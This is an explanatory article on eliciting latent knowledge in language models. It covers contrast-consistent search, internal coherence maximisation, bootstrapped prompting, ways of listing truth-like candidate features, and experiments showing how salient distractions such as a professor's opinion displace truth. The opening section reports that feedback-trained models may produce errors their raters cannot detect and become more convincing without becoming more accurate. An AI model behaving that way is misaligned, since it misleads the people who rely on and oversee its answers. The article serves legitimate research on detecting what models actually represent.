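# Choosing the true candidate: using a few trusted labels after unsupervised search for truth in language models

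## The proposal and the tools it uses

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of finding out what an AI system takes to be true when people cannot check the answer and cannot be sure that the system's statements reflect it. One proposal for language models has two stages. First, an unsupervised search, which uses no correct answers, finds a few features in the model's internal states that behave as truth should. Then a small amount of trusted information is used to pick the right one. Collin Burns, then at the University of California, Berkeley, described the idea in December 2022, along with a method for the search.

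The need arises from how developers train language models. A model first learns to predict text that people wrote, mistakes included, and developers then adjust it using demonstrations and ratings from human judges. Neither kind of training aims directly at truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and that a model rewarded for text that looks true may learn to produce errors its raters cannot detect. They argue that larger models would not fix this, because the problem is the training objective, not the model's abilities. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, cite evidence for the concern about raters, from work in which human feedback made models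 more convincing to people without making them more accurate.

There is also direct evidence that models encode facts that they don't express in their answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) gave three open models about 1,700 factual questions, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and measured how often a scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A classifier reading the models' internal states outperformed every score based on the probabilities the models assigned to their own words, by a relative average of 40% (57% for one model, but only 14% for another). On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. However, the questions covered facts anyone can look up, such as spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. The classifier had also learned from about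 2,000 questions with known answers, and nobody has such a training set for facts that humans can't determine.

A model that represents truths people don't know may have at least two truth-like features, meaning features whose answers are coherent in the way true answers would be, whether or not they are true. The *model-belief feature*, which the search is meant to find, gives the answers the model represents as true. The *human-belief feature* gives what people would believe, up to and including what well-informed people with good tools would conclude. The two will mostly agree on questions that people can settle, which makes them hard to tell apart. Burns guessed in 2022 that the models of the day represented roughly what a human would say is true and nothing beyond it, and that a separate model-belief feature would appear only in more capable systems. If he was right, an experiment on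 one of those models could show that a search finds something truth-like, but not that it picks out the model-belief feature over the human-belief one, because the two were not yet separate.

### Activations, linear probes and contrast pairs

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every word or piece of a word. These numbers are called activations, and anyone with access to the model can record them.

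A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a yes-or-no property from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. In symbols, p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b), where φ(x) is the vector of activations on text x, θ is the direction given by the weights, b is the constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Researchers usually find θ by collecting statements labeled true or false and looking for a direction that separates them.

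Researchers can use contrast pairs instead of the labels. A contrast pair is the same question answered once "Yes" and once "No", such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A researcher can be sure that one statement is true and the other false without knowing which is which. This holds even for a question nobody can answer, as long as it has a definite answer.

### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

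Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues, trains a linear probe to give confident and opposite answers to the two halves of each contrast pair. The probe assigns probability p⁺ to the "Yes" statement and p⁻ to the "No" statement.

A probe could ignore the question and depend only on the last word, giving p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 every time. Its answers would be perfectly confident and perfectly opposite, but it would answer "Yes" to everything. To prevent this, before training, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. This normalisation removes whatever the last word adds uniformly to its half of the data.

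The subtraction relies on "Yes" being the right answer to some questions and "No" to others. If "Yes" were always correct, truth would coincide with the last word, and the normalisation should remove both. Canavan and colleagues tested this with proposed solutions to school maths problems. Training only on correct solutions made CCS significantly worse. By the same reasoning, training only on incorrect ones should have been just as harmful, but CCS did about as well as before or better, and nobody seems to have a firm explanation.

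The probe then learns by minimising the following quantity, its loss, averaged over all the pairs:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand part, the consistency term, penalizes probes that accept both statements or reject both. It is 0.64 when p⁺ = p⁻ = 0.9, for example. A probe that gives 0.5 to every statement makes this term zero without telling the two statements apart, but the right-hand part, the confidence term, adds 0.25 per pair for that probe. The confidence term isn't enough alone either, because a probe can make it zero by giving 0 to every statement, in which case the consistency term is 1. The sum is zero only when one statement of each pair gets 1 and the other gets 0.

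This standard account of the two terms is incomplete. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes with one term removed. On a dataset of number comparisons, accuracy stayed at 100% with only the confidence term but was 66% with only the consistency term. The consistency term did no better when they blocked the 0.5 solution by other means. They found that the confidence term also pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a great deal. CCS therefore favours features with high salience, meaning those that are prominent in the activations, and can find truth only if truth is prominent.

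To answer a new question, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻), and compares the result with 0.5. Across ten datasets and five models, Burns and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 71.2%. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. In another test, they put a string of absurdly wrong answers before each question. When asked directly, one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, whereas CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result is suggestive, but the researchers noticed that a string of correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the odd format rather than the falsehoods.

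### The missing sign

Even a perfect run of CCS doesn't show whether the probe marks true statements or false ones, because both kinds of probe have the same loss. Suppose that for "Are cats mammals?" a probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1. The consistency term is 0, the confidence term is 0.01, and the answer is "Yes". Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every probability p into 1 − p, so the reversed probe gives p⁺ = 0.1 and p⁻ = 0.9. Both loss terms stay the same, but the answer becomes "No". The reversal flips the answer to every question in this way without changing the loss.

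The tie is exact only when p⁺ and p⁻ sum to 1. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the probe's loss is 0.05 and the reversed probe's is 0.02, a difference that has nothing to do with truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the original confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. They replaced it with min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², which treats both alike, and proved that a probe and its opposite then always have equal loss (0.02 each in this example).

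So even when the search returns a single feature, the method needs one bit of outside information, the answer to a single either-or question. Burns and colleagues took that bit from the test answers: they scored both readings of each probe and reported the better one. A score chosen this way cannot fall below 50%, an advantage that direct questioning did not have. They also described a way to get the bit without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and whichever side the probe puts it on must be the false side. This works only if the model handles "and" properly, and they offered it as a possibility in principle. Three years later, Canavan and colleagues were still using the correct answers to choose between the two readings.

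The arithmetic of the example also applies to each question separately, so reversing a probe's answers to only some of the questions does not change the symmetric loss. Farquhar and colleagues proved more generally that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe reports that property and has the best possible loss. Their theorem does not guarantee that a *linear* probe can do this, or that training would find such a probe. But the loss alone cannot keep the list of truth-like features short. If the list is short, it must be because of what language models represent.

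### Burns's four hypotheses

Burns's argument started from the idea that the list of candidates would be short. He stated the argument as four hypotheses about a future model that knows far more than people do.

He first supposed that such a model consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features. Computing whether a statement is true, or whether a human would think it true, helps the model predict text. Computing whether Bill Gates would think it true rarely helps unless the text mentions him.

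Burns next hypothesized that researchers can find and list all of these features. After CCS finds one, they could search for another that has a low loss and whose answers do not correlate with those of the features already found, and repeat this until they find no new ones.

Burns also argued that the model's own belief is on the list. Given a run of very hard questions with correct answers, a good enough predictor should continue with correct answers to similar questions, provided it knows them. To do that, it has to infer that the text so far is true. Representing truth internally would therefore be useful for prediction, even where no human could judge what is true. He put the chance of this at 75 to 80%, but most of that estimate rested on the qualification that if the model did not represent truth in this way by default, a change of prompt or training would easily make it do so.

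The last hypothesis was that the information still missing can be supplied. Each bit halves the list of candidates, so b bits are enough to choose among 2^b. Burns usually imagined 1 to 3 bits remaining, a choice among two to eight features, and thought that even 10 bits, or 1,024 features, would probably not be very different. Choosing the sign, which distinguishes a feature from its opposite, takes one more bit unless the list already counts the two separately.

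Burns hoped to supply these bits without supervision too, for instance by looking for the feature that stays confident where people have no opinion. Other researchers would use labels. Canavan and colleagues describe a method in which unsupervised search finds several salient concepts and labelled data from an easier task rules out the wrong ones. They tested versions of this method and found none reliable.

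Of the four hypotheses, the claim that the number of features is small has been criticized most directly. Farquhar and colleagues reject it because they argue that a model trained on the internet benefits from representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and that each of these sets of beliefs is about as coherent as the truth. Burns had partly anticipated this objection by using the word "consistently", which excludes a point of view from the features counted for ordinary questions if the model computes it only when a prompt calls for it. That reply seems fair, but it makes the number of features depend on the prompts, and that number can only be determined by experiment.

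### Simplicity, and what the labels are for

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report that posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, thought the contrast between supervised and unsupervised methods was a distraction. He replied to Burns that unsupervised methods mostly work when the model represents truth simply enough, and that ordinary supervised training with a preference for simple solutions needs much the same condition. If truth lies along a single direction, reading it off is far simpler than almost any way of computing answers that merely look true, so rival features are not much of a problem. He thought the main question was whether "report the truth" is simpler to decode from a model than "use what you know to give whichever answer minimises the loss". He thought it probably is, at least for some time after models pass human level. But he saw no clear reason why a model that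 understands things humans do not would represent human-language claims about those things in a very simple form.

Christiano did not think the CCS results settled this. Features close to what a model is about to say are bound to be easy to read, so only the improvement over the model's direct answers counts as evidence. He put that improvement at about half the distance to the probe trained with labels. The paper's averages give a smaller share, at 4 of 16.5 points over the corrected direct answers and about 8 of 21 over the uncorrected ones. The supervised probe is also an imperfect measure of honest answers, since its labels teach it what the task is.

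More recent measurements suggest that his doubt was justified. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares two directions in a model's activations, a general one that tracks truth and a second that gets plain statements right but their negations wrong. In an early layer, the second direction accounts for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general one for about 0.1. By the middle layers, the general direction accounts for more. For arithmetic and some factual tasks, however, the probes settle less clearly on a stable direction, and the depth at which truth becomes readable depends on whether the model can recall the answer or has to reason in several steps. Truth is therefore represented most simply for recalled facts, which are also the easiest for people to check. People are more likely to want this procedure for questions that require reasoning and are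 harder to check.

Christiano and Burns also discussed how to use the labels people have. Christiano wrote that adding labels to the training could only make the method more likely to work, but that anyone who *needs* them for good performance should probably assume that the probe is overfitting, that is, matching the labelled examples without having found the truth. He was unsure whether to train on consistency and validate with labels, or to train on labels and validate with consistency. Burns agreed that unsupervised methods were mainly useful for validation, but he did not see how consistency could validate a probe trained on labels. If such a probe proved consistent in ways people can check, they would learn little they did not already know. EleutherAI, an open research group that found that CCS results varied widely between runs, later included labels in training by adding a supervised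 term to its successor method, VINC-S.

A third option is to use labels to choose from a short list of features, which addresses much of the worry about overfitting. A probe with several thousand adjustable weights can fit almost any pattern of answers to a few hundred questions, so a good fit proves little. Eight fixed features can produce only eight patterns, so if only one of them matches thirty independent labels, the match is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the method can work only if the list includes the right feature, and the labels used to choose a feature cannot also provide an unbiased test of that choice.

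In order, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Write each question as a contrast pair and record the model's activations on both halves.
2. Run the unsupervised search repeatedly and keep every truth-like feature it returns. Each one is a *candidate*. A candidate can also be a complete set of answers with no direction behind it: *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a search for labels that the model can predict from one another.
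3. Check that the model's belief could be on the list at all, since no later step can put it back.
4. Merge the candidates that give nearly the same answers, count what is left, and work out how many trusted labels the choice will take. A *trusted label* is an answer known to be right for reasons that do not depend on any candidate.
5. Look for *disagreement cases*, questions to which two surviving candidates give different answers. A label on any other question cannot separate those two.
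6. Obtain trusted labels for these cases from a source other than people's existing beliefs, because the human-belief feature would match any label that came from there.
7. Strike out the candidates that the labels contradict, and fix the sign of the one that remains.
8. Test inside the model whether it actually uses the chosen feature when it produces its answers.
9. Where several candidates survive and disagree, give no answer.

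## Producing candidates and checking that truth can be among them

Researchers can produce candidates in four main ways. Two search the model's activations and return directions, which can be used to answer any new question written as a contrast pair. The other two use the model's predictions and return a label for each question in a given set.

### Candidates from the activations

CCS starts from a random direction and adjusts it to lower the loss, so different starting points can lead to different probes. Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss. A candidate list should keep the other nine too, although they may be near-copies. Schouten and Bloem trained 30 probes on each of nine datasets. For statements about cities, accuracy was 99% with almost no variation. For a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it averaged 71%, with a standard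 deviation of 14 points. Schouten and Bloem found that CCS was unreliable where the contrast pairs failed to isolate a single feature, which left several features for the search to find.

Farquhar and colleagues found that restarting the search can produce two rival candidates. Their prompt described a character, Alice, who sorts texts by topic correctly except when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. They trained 50 probes that differed only in their starting points. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answer. However, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce this result on three other models, where CCS mostly gave the right answers. Researchers can also produce different candidates deliberately, by searching again at right angles to the probes they already have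 or by training classifiers to disagree.

Principal component analysis takes little compute and needs no random start, so it returns the same ranked list of candidates on each run. For each contrast pair, a researcher subtracts the normalised "No" activation from the normalised "Yes" activation. The principal components are perpendicular directions, ranked by how much these differences vary along them. The sign of a pair's projection onto a component gives the answer. Burns and colleagues measured 70.1% accuracy for the top component alone, against 71.2% for CCS.

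However, the components are ranked by variance, and truth may not be what varies most. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop ending each statement about cities, the top component scored 51%, while CCS typically scored 98%. They proposed a method that looks for directions along which the two halves of a pair cancel out, relative to how much the activations vary along those directions. It scored 99% on the same data. Like principal component analysis, it has an exact solution and returns several directions, each with an eigenvalue. The eigenvalues help in judging how many contrasting features the data contain.

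### Candidates from the model's predictions

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searches for a complete set of labels with a high score:

U = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

Here xᵢ is a question with a proposed answer, yᵢ is its label ("True" or "False"), and P is the probability the model gives that label after reading the other examples and their labels. The sum, called mutual predictability, is high when the labels seem to follow a single concept that the model has learned. The last term counts contradictory pairs, such as two different answers to one maths problem that are both labelled "True". The constant α, which usually starts at 50, sets the balance between the two terms.

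Without the contradiction term, the search can label everything "True", which makes each label easy to predict from the rest. The search did this almost every time on a dataset comparing chatbot responses, but rarely on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

A set of n questions has 2ⁿ possible labellings, too many to score. ICM starts with about eight randomly labelled examples, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps any change that raises the score, and keeps a change that lowers the score by d with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks during the search. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 1 is kept about 90% of the time at the first step and 46% at the thousandth. Accepting some lower scores helps the search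 escape a poor early labelling.

Models trained on ICM's labels scored 90.9% on TruthfulQA and 77.0% on checking solutions to school maths problems. Models trained on correct labels scored 92.0% and 78.1%, and CCS scored 63.0% and 67.0%. ICM was about 80% accurate at deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote, while human annotators were 60% accurate. Models also did better when prompted with ICM's labels than with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, perhaps because even ICM's errors fit how the model already represents the task.

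Unlike CCS, ICM also produces a proposed sign, because its labels are words the model has already learned. Reversing every label may leave the set free of contradictions, but the model will usually assign the reversed set a lower probability. The search tends to recover even when it starts with every label wrong. This helps accuracy, but it probably also means that restarts add few new candidates.

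In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code and settings. On the chatbot comparisons, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and someone without the correct answers would not know when to stop. They also found that the TruthfulQA result may be inflated, because the consistency check used information about which answers to a question share the same correct label. Recognising one false answer could therefore reveal that several others were false.

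Their alternative, bootstrapped few-shot prompting, is much simpler. The model first labels some questions without examples. The researchers then put eight of these labelled questions into a prompt, have the model label the questions again, and repeat this with up to 128 of the new labels. On the maths task, accuracy never exceeded about 61% with random labels in the prompt and reached about 68% with correct ones. Two rounds of bootstrapping closed much of that gap. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, whereas ICM needed hours for 256. The two methods' labels are often similarly accurate on standard datasets, so bootstrapping is the more practical source of candidates.

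Both methods depend heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) analyses them as exact or approximate attempts to find the set of answers to which the model assigns the highest joint probability. According to their theory, this succeeds when the model's probabilities are close to those of the process that generates the correct answers. If a popular error is more predictable than the truth, the same search should return the error. Shrivastava and colleagues give a similar warning about human beliefs that are consistent and prominent but wrong. ICM can also miss a concept altogether. When its developers invented a preference for poems containing the word "sun" and asked only which poem was better, ICM did no better than guessing.

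### How a more prominent feature displaces truth

If the list of candidates doesn't include truth, the one that best fits the labels will be wrong, and the choice may not look unusual.

The CCS loss does not prevent this, because any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it, as Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023. In their experiments, training often found the wrong property. They added the word "Banana" to half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. Many CCS probes then identified the added word perfectly, and their accuracy on the reviews themselves fell to chance. Principal components also picked out the added word. When the prompt instead included Alice's opinion of each review, the methods mostly predicted her opinion. It is unclear whether this candidate represents her opinion, because it could be a simple check on whether Alice's word matches the word at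 the end of the prompt.

CCS can detect "Banana" even though the word appears in both halves of a pair, and a probe that detected only the word would give both halves the same answer. The likely explanation, from the discussion under a companion post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, is that models also seem to represent combinations of features, in this case whether a text pairs "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". That combination reverses between the two halves of every pair, as truth does. Subtracting the average from each half doesn't remove it, because it takes both values within each half.

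Laurito and colleagues designed cluster normalisation to remove such combinations. They average the two activations of each pair, which keeps what the halves have in common, then group the pairs by these averages and normalise each group separately. Within the "Banana" group, the unwanted combination depends only on whether the text ends in "positive" or "negative", so the subtraction removes it. With random words added, the method raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and that of the top component from 51% to 81%. With Alice's opinion added, it raised CCS from 56% to 77%, but the top component only from 68% to 69%. However, if "Yes" were the right answer to every question in a group, the subtraction would remove truth as well. It therefore seems wiser to add the method's candidates to the list than to let them replace the others.

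Random words are an artificial distraction, and the evidence about real rival beliefs is less clear. In their post, Farquhar and colleagues describe trying to make CCS find the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, but they got inconsistent probes with low accuracy, possibly because of a bug or because the model was too weak. Most of them still thought it 90 to 95% likely that CCS can find other entities' beliefs.

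### The 2026 stress tests

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on harder data. They compared CCS, principal components and bootstrapped prompting with easy-to-hard generalization, which trains on questions people can label in the hope that the result also holds on harder ones. Their easy questions were about which of two numbers is larger. They used the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, an open model. Both are far weaker than the systems the proposal is meant for.

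The first test used the 8-billion-parameter version and school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers picked one of the two at random and either stated that a professor agreed with its answer (sycophancy), gave it extra punctuation, or rewrote it in the past or future tense. None of these changes indicated which solution was right. The professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Added punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by at most 5 points, and changed tense by at most 2. The researchers suggest that the model represents the professor's opinion more prominently than the other two features. If so, the most harmful distraction was also the one most like a human-belief feature. Cluster normalisation made no appreciable difference to CCS or principal components here.

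They also used real statements with two sets of labels. Naming the desired concept in the prompt was not enough to make these methods find it. LIAR contains political statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. When it asked about accuracy, the same was true of every method except ensembles of principal components. Civil Comments is a collection of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the labels for sexually explicit content.

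The third test varied the balance of the training data. It used the maths solutions described earlier and a more realistic set of computer command sequences, some of which were part of an attempt to download and run malware. The score was the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, the probe trained on number comparisons scored 0.87 on the larger model, and no other method exceeded 0.75. On the smaller model this probe scored only 0.67, although CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data. The unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to prominent features such as answer length.

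The last test mixed maths with political claims that have no factual answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give these claims intermediate scores. To measure this, the researchers divided the variation among the maths scores by the variation in the whole mixture:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G and P are the scores on maths and on politics, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. The measure is near 1 if the political scores cluster tightly around the middle of the maths scores, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores look the same. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6, although some ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. CCS had largely learned to tell maths from politics, and bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers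 as correct.

These results are less damaging to the two-stage proposal than they might seem, because most of the methods returned only one set of answers. The tests show that the most prominent candidate is often wrong, but leave open whether a longer list would include the truth.

### Averaging many candidates

Canavan and colleagues also tried something close to the proposal. They built ensembles of 128 or 256 directions, using either the first principal components or random directions, and combined the members' scores in two ways.

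Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time, without using labels. A probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the training questions, and −1 otherwise. This aligns the probes' signs with one another, but if most of them follow political leaning, the ensemble will too.

The other version weights each probe by its success on the labelled number comparisons, in proportion to e^((s − 0.5)/0.1), where s is the chance that the probe ranks a true comparison above a false one. A probe with s = 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance (s = 0.5). But if the other 127 probes in an ensemble of 128 are all at chance, they still hold about 70% of the total weight. The labels therefore shift an average, whereas the proposal would use them to eliminate candidates. Labels on number comparisons also can't separate the model's belief from human belief,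 since both give the same answers.

On LIAR, the ensembles built from principal components were the only methods whose answers followed factual accuracy more than political leaning. A weighted sum can track truth only if at least one of its parts does, so the components must have contained some information about truth even where the top one followed politics. This is probably the study's most encouraging result for listing candidates first and choosing among them later. However, the same ensembles failed on Civil Comments. Rescaling the probes so that none dominated because of its size worsened the results with the professor's opinion. Training one probe on both the CCS loss and the easy labels was also unreliable.

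Even these results include some help that a real user would lack. The researchers used the true answers to choose the sign of each purely unsupervised probe, so the test leaves out the risk of reading a probe backwards. They also needed correct answers to choose the layer where CCS worked best on the original maths problems. Farquhar and colleagues ran a fairer test in their experiment with Alice and companies, where they set the sign using only the other topics and then scored the probes on companies.

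### Checks to run before using any labels

The first check needs only the text of the questions. A researcher can compute surface properties, such as answer length, opening word, punctuation, source dataset and any opinion mentioned in the prompt, and compare each candidate's answers with them. Only a near-perfect match is a good reason to drop a candidate, because a weaker one could arise if, for example, longer answers are correct more often. The researcher should also drop candidates that give almost every question the same answer, unless there is reason to think the data are that unbalanced.

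A researcher can test the search by planting a known distraction, randomly adding one of two words or a professor's opinion to the questions, and then running the search again. If the planted feature replaces the earlier candidates, an unnoticed distraction could have displaced truth from the original list in the same way.

Rewording the prompt can make truth easier for an unsupervised search to find. Laurito and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on claims that included common misconceptions. The top principal component scored 66% with a plain prompt and 79% with instructions to interpret each claim literally. A probe trained with labels scored 81% both times, so the information was equally available under both prompts, but the unsupervised search missed much of it under the plain one. The list should therefore include candidates from several prompts. Adding a few questions without factual answers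 can also expose candidates that merely sort questions by subject or assign full confidence to answers on matters of opinion.

A final check needs no new trusted labels. The researcher trains an ordinary supervised probe on related questions that people have already settled and compares it with the best candidate on such questions. If the supervised probe succeeds and every candidate fails, the search is at fault. If both fail, the model may not represent the answers in that layer in a form a linear probe can read, or may not compute them at all, and the researcher needs a different layer, prompt or model. If both succeed, at least one candidate matches the truth on these settled questions. The human-belief feature would also pass this check, and Farquhar and colleagues knew of no objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features a search has recovered.

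## Counting how many candidates are really different

An unsupervised search can return twenty directions that all give the same answers, so counting directions can greatly overstate the number of different candidates.

### Twenty directions from one search

Recursive CCS, an idea of the researcher Nora Belrose, forces the search to keep finding new directions:

1. Run CCS and record the direction θ₁ of the probe it finds.
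2. Run CCS again, allowing only directions at right angles to θ₁, and record θ₂.
3. Continue, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones.

The second step is equivalent to removing each activation's component along θ₁. A researcher scales θ₁ to length 1, replaces each activation x with x − (x·θ₁)θ₁, and runs ordinary CCS on the result, so the new probe can't use the quantity that the first one measured.

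In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger ran 20 rounds on two models, UnifiedQA, which has 11 billion parameters and had extra training in answering questions, and GPT-J, which was trained only to predict text. He used only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. When he trained on all the datasets together, deleting the first direction lowered CCS's accuracy on UnifiedQA from 92% to 91%. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds, and less on UnifiedQA than on GPT-J.

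Roger concluded that finding the model's belief would take at least 20 bits of information, far more than the one to three that Burns had imagined. Picking one of 20 directions takes only about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20), but Roger had found in earlier experiments that combinations of two such probes were also good candidates. If each of the 20 directions can be in or out of a combination, there are 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and picking one takes 20 bits.

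That number is probably much too high as a count of different candidates. On any question where all 20 probes favor the same answer, every plain sum of their scores favors it too, so the million sums can differ only where the original 20 already disagree. Roger measured how accurate the probes were, but not how often they disagreed. Burns made a similar point in his reply. He cared about features that were "functionally different", and his best guess was that the 20 directions were 20 ways of separating the same two clusters. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with a thousand dimensions, a great many planes will fit between them.

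Another of Roger's experiments shows that we can learn little about a direction from its accuracy alone. He scored untrained probes with random directions, and they averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because he, like Burns and colleagues, counted the better of each probe's two readings. Burns doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets, and noted that going from 75% to 95% still cuts the errors to a fifth. Even so, a direction from a late round of recursive CCS should at least beat random directions on the same data before it goes on the list of candidates.

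Restarting the search produced much less variety. Roger ran CCS ten times on single datasets and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Where CCS was accurate, it found roughly the same direction each time. He counted even 0.4 as quite similar, which is reasonable because two random directions in UnifiedQA's 1,024-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 1/√1024, or 0.03. Restarts can still lead to different answers, as they did in the experiment with Alice and companies.

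Roger also checked whether the probes were coherent on questions outside their training data. A probe that gives 0.4 to every statement has a CCS loss of (0.8 − 1)² + 0.4² = 0.2, the lowest possible for a constant guess. On test questions, the trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than this. They often gave very high probabilities to both halves of a pair, or very low probabilities to both. Their answers could still be right. If "Yes" is correct and a probe gives p⁺ = 0.95 and p⁻ = 0.8, its loss is about 1.2, but its averaged estimate for "Yes" is 0.575, which is on the correct side of 0.5. Burns was not very worried, because an unsupervised search can include the hard questions in its training data. Still, a low training loss is weak evidence that a direction is truth-like on other questions, which matters when counting candidates.

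### What deleting one direction can show

Roger then used labels to compute the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, Δ, and deleted that direction from every activation. Afterwards, both CCS and supervised probes did no better than chance. This single direction seemed to contain everything a linear probe could use, even though deleting CCS's own direction had lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. Roger inferred that CCS is a poor tool for experiments that try to remove truth from a model. Burns found the result encouraging because it suggested to him that there was functionally just one truth-like feature.

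A commenter objected that this might be a fact about linear algebra rather than about language models, and got the same result with invented data in which two separate coordinates each predicted the label. Alex Mennen explained why with an example. Suppose that each of n coordinates equals the same quantity X plus a little independent noise. Each coordinate is then a good probe for X, so there are n perpendicular probes. But subtracting the average of the coordinates from each one removes X from all of them. Roger agreed that nothing here was specific to neural networks, but added that the result does not hold for every dataset, because a few extreme values can move an average without changing which side most of the points are on.

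The objection seems decisive for supervised probes. Deleting Δ gives the true and false statements the same average activation. Logistic regression, the usual way to train such a probe, then fits its training data best when every weight is zero.

This would happen even if there were two different candidates. Suppose one coordinate records what the model believes and another records what people believe, each as +1 or −1, and the two agree on 90% of questions. If the model is always right and the disagreements are spread evenly across true and false statements, the average is (1, 0.8) for true statements and (−1, −0.8) for false ones. Once Δ is removed, logistic regression can't learn anything from the true labels, even though the two original coordinates disagree on 10% of questions. CCS uses no labels, so its failure isn't guaranteed in the same way, but that failure doesn't show how many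 different sets of answers there were before Δ was removed. Roger's result is therefore compatible with one candidate or with several.

### Eight features from three facts

Commenters on Burns's 2022 post had already argued about whether the number of truth-like features could be exponentially large, and one constructed an example in which it is.

Suppose a model has three-dimensional activations and represents three facts, each on its own coordinate. In the first contrast pair, the "Yes" half has the activation (1, 0, 0) and the "No" half has (−1, 0, 0). The second and third pairs use the second and third coordinates in the same way. Any direction (s₁, s₂, s₃) in which each entry is 1 or −1 gives opposite values to the two halves of every pair. On the second pair, for example, it gives s₂ for "Yes" and −s₂ for "No". Multiplying the direction by a large enough number makes the probe arbitrarily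 confident, so the CCS loss can be made arbitrarily close to zero. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such directions, one for each possible set of answers. The direction (1, 1, 1) accepts all three facts, while (1, 1, −1) rejects only the third.

The normalisation step in CCS does little to reduce the number of candidates. With three questions, it cancels the two directions that give every question the same answer but leaves the other six. With d facts in d dimensions, there are 2ᵈ directions before normalisation, which is a 309-digit number for d = 1,024.

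The commenter did not think that real networks store facts one by one like this. Networks might instead store facts in groups, such as the claims that Democrats accept and Republicans reject. If truth later became useful to a network, it could select the right combination of groups instead of building a new feature. With a few hundred groups, the number of possible combinations would be 2 to the power of a few hundred.

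Another commenter replied that the number of features cannot grow exponentially with a model's width d, because it can grow no faster than the number of parameters. The number of parameters grows as d² at a fixed depth, or roughly as d² log d if the best depth grows with the logarithm of the width, as some research suggests. The commenter later explained that "feature" here meant something like an effective dimension, and that the number of such dimensions grows only with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states.

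The two sides were counting different things. In the example, one count is of the three features, which are the coordinates, and the other is of the eight ways to assign a sign to each coordinate. The counts are consistent, since log₂ 8 = 3.

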